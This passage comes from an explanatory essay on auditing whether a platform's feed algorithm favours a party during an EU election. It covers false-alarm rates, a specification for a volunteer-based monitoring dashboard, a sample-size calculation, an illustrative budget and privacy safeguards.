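| Forecast no rain | 23 days | 222 days |

The forecaster wrongly predicted rain on only 15% of the dry days, but 32% of her rain forecasts were wrong. The gap between these two figures grows as the event becomes rarer. Assuming serious harm was present in 20% of months, Dashboard B was right two times out of three when it turned red. If harm is present in only 1% of months, a red light from the same dashboard will be right about 7% of the time, and readers may understandably learn to ignore it after a dozen false alarms.

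The dashboard could raise an alarm only after two red readings in a row. If the errors in the two readings are independent, its alarms will be right 39% of the time. But it will miss 36% of serious harms instead of 20%, and its alarms will come later.

Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed event depends on how people respond to alarms. JWGFVR notes that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often can be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. For an algorithm, a weak signal could prompt an easy check, such as a second measurement, while an accusation of political bias should wait for stronger evidence. Readers will tolerate more false alarms if the alarms don't burden them and the dashboard later explains what caused each one.

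### A specification for one feed

Suppose an EU country is about to hold a national election, and people want to know whether a large platform's feed has started to favour one party. The following design is an illustration, not an existing project:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Measure | Each party's share of the posts in people's ranked feeds, minus its share in their chronological feeds |
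| Who measures | A university observatory with several funders, none of them a party or the platform |
| Baseline | Chronological feeds of the same volunteers, limited to accounts they already followed at the start |
| Normal level | The average gap for each party over the eight weeks before the campaign |
| Sample | 600 usable pairs of feeds a week |
| Margin of error | ±0.8 percentage points for each weekly gap |
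| Amber | A party's gap is more than 2 points from its normal level |
| Red | The gap stays beyond that line, in the same direction, for a second week |
| Platform's response | A public explanation within three working days of a red reading, or 24 hours in the final week |
| Regulator's response | A public decision within ten working days on whether to demand the platform's data |
| Expiry | Red lapses after 14 days unless a new reading supports it |

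The baseline excludes newly followed accounts because the algorithm may have led volunteers to them. The margin of error uses the same assumptions as the earlier example of a weekly figure, a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two feeds:

1.96 × 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ 600) = 0.76

With this sample, a lasting shift of 3 points would turn the display amber in about 99% of weeks, a 2-point shift in about half, and a 1-point shift almost never. The page should therefore state that it cannot reliably detect shifts smaller than 3 points, so that nobody mistakes green for proof of neutrality.

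False alarms can come from chance differences between volunteers, but also from real events. A scandal, for example, could make one party's posts more engaging and push them up the feed without any change to the algorithm. Before the campaign, an outside statistician should run the dashboard on older data, add shifts of known size to some weeks and publish how many the dashboard detected. Suppose it showed a red reading in 98% of the weeks with an added 3-point shift and in 5% of ordinary weeks. If the chance that the platform has made such a change is 5% before the reading, a red reading raises it to about 51%. That justifies demanding an explanation, but not accusing the platform of taking sides.

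The platform might also adjust its algorithm to suit the test. For example, it could keep a party's share of posts steady while moving those posts further down the feed, where fewer people look. The observatory can guard against this by also recording each post's position and publishing its analysis of those positions only after the vote. It should also publish a review of every amber and red reading within two months, including false alarms.

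The response deadlines would need a written agreement before the campaign. If the platform refused to sign, the display could still show how many days the platform had left a red reading unexplained. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, could promise to meet its own deadline even if the platform did not cooperate.

#### Money

The project would run for 24 weeks: eight before the campaign, twelve during it and four afterwards. To have 600 usable pairs each week, the observatory might need 900 volunteers. If about 13% of the people it invited installed the browser extension, as in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, it would have to approach about 7,000. A rough budget, with assumed prices, might look like this:

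| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Six staff for nine months at €6,500 a month each | €351,000 |
| Payments to 900 volunteers at €5 a week | €108,000 |
| Inviting 7,000 people at €5 each | €35,000 |
| Software and secure storage | €85,000 |
| Outside statistician, security test and legal advice | €60,000 |
| Total | €639,000 |

Staff account for more than half of the total, so a second election would cost almost as much even though the software would already exist. The budget covers only desktop browsers. The observatory could check some phones with test accounts, but it would have to publish those results separately because test accounts have no real history on the platform.

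#### Privacy

A person's feed can reveal her politics, religion or health, and it contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. The extension should therefore sort the posts on the volunteer's computer and send the observatory only the number and position of each party's posts. Volunteers would have to give explicit consent, because European law gives special protection to data about political opinions. They should be able to pause the extension or delete their data at any time.

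This protection makes the results harder to check, because nobody can rescore a post that the extension has discarded. A reasonable compromise is to keep links to public posts from a published list of party and candidate accounts, and nothing from private individuals. Outsiders could then verify most of the scoring. The observatory should also publish monthly figures by age and region, because a shift in one group may not show up in the national average. It should leave out any group with fewer than 50 volunteers, which may mean publishing nothing for a small region.
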